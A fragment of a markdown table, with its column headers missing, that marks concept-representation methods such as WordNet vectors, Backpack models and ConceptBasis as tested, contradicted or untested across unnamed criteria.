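| Pairs of opposites | tested | contradicted | untested | tested | contradicted | untested | tested |
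| WordNet vectors | tested | tested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Built-in terms (Backpack, Steerling) | tested | untested | tested | tested | untested | untested | tested |
| Atoms Theory | untested | tested | untested | tested | untested | untested | untested |
| Concept Component Analysis | tested | untested | untested | tested | untested | untested | untested |
| ConceptBasis | tested | tested | tested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
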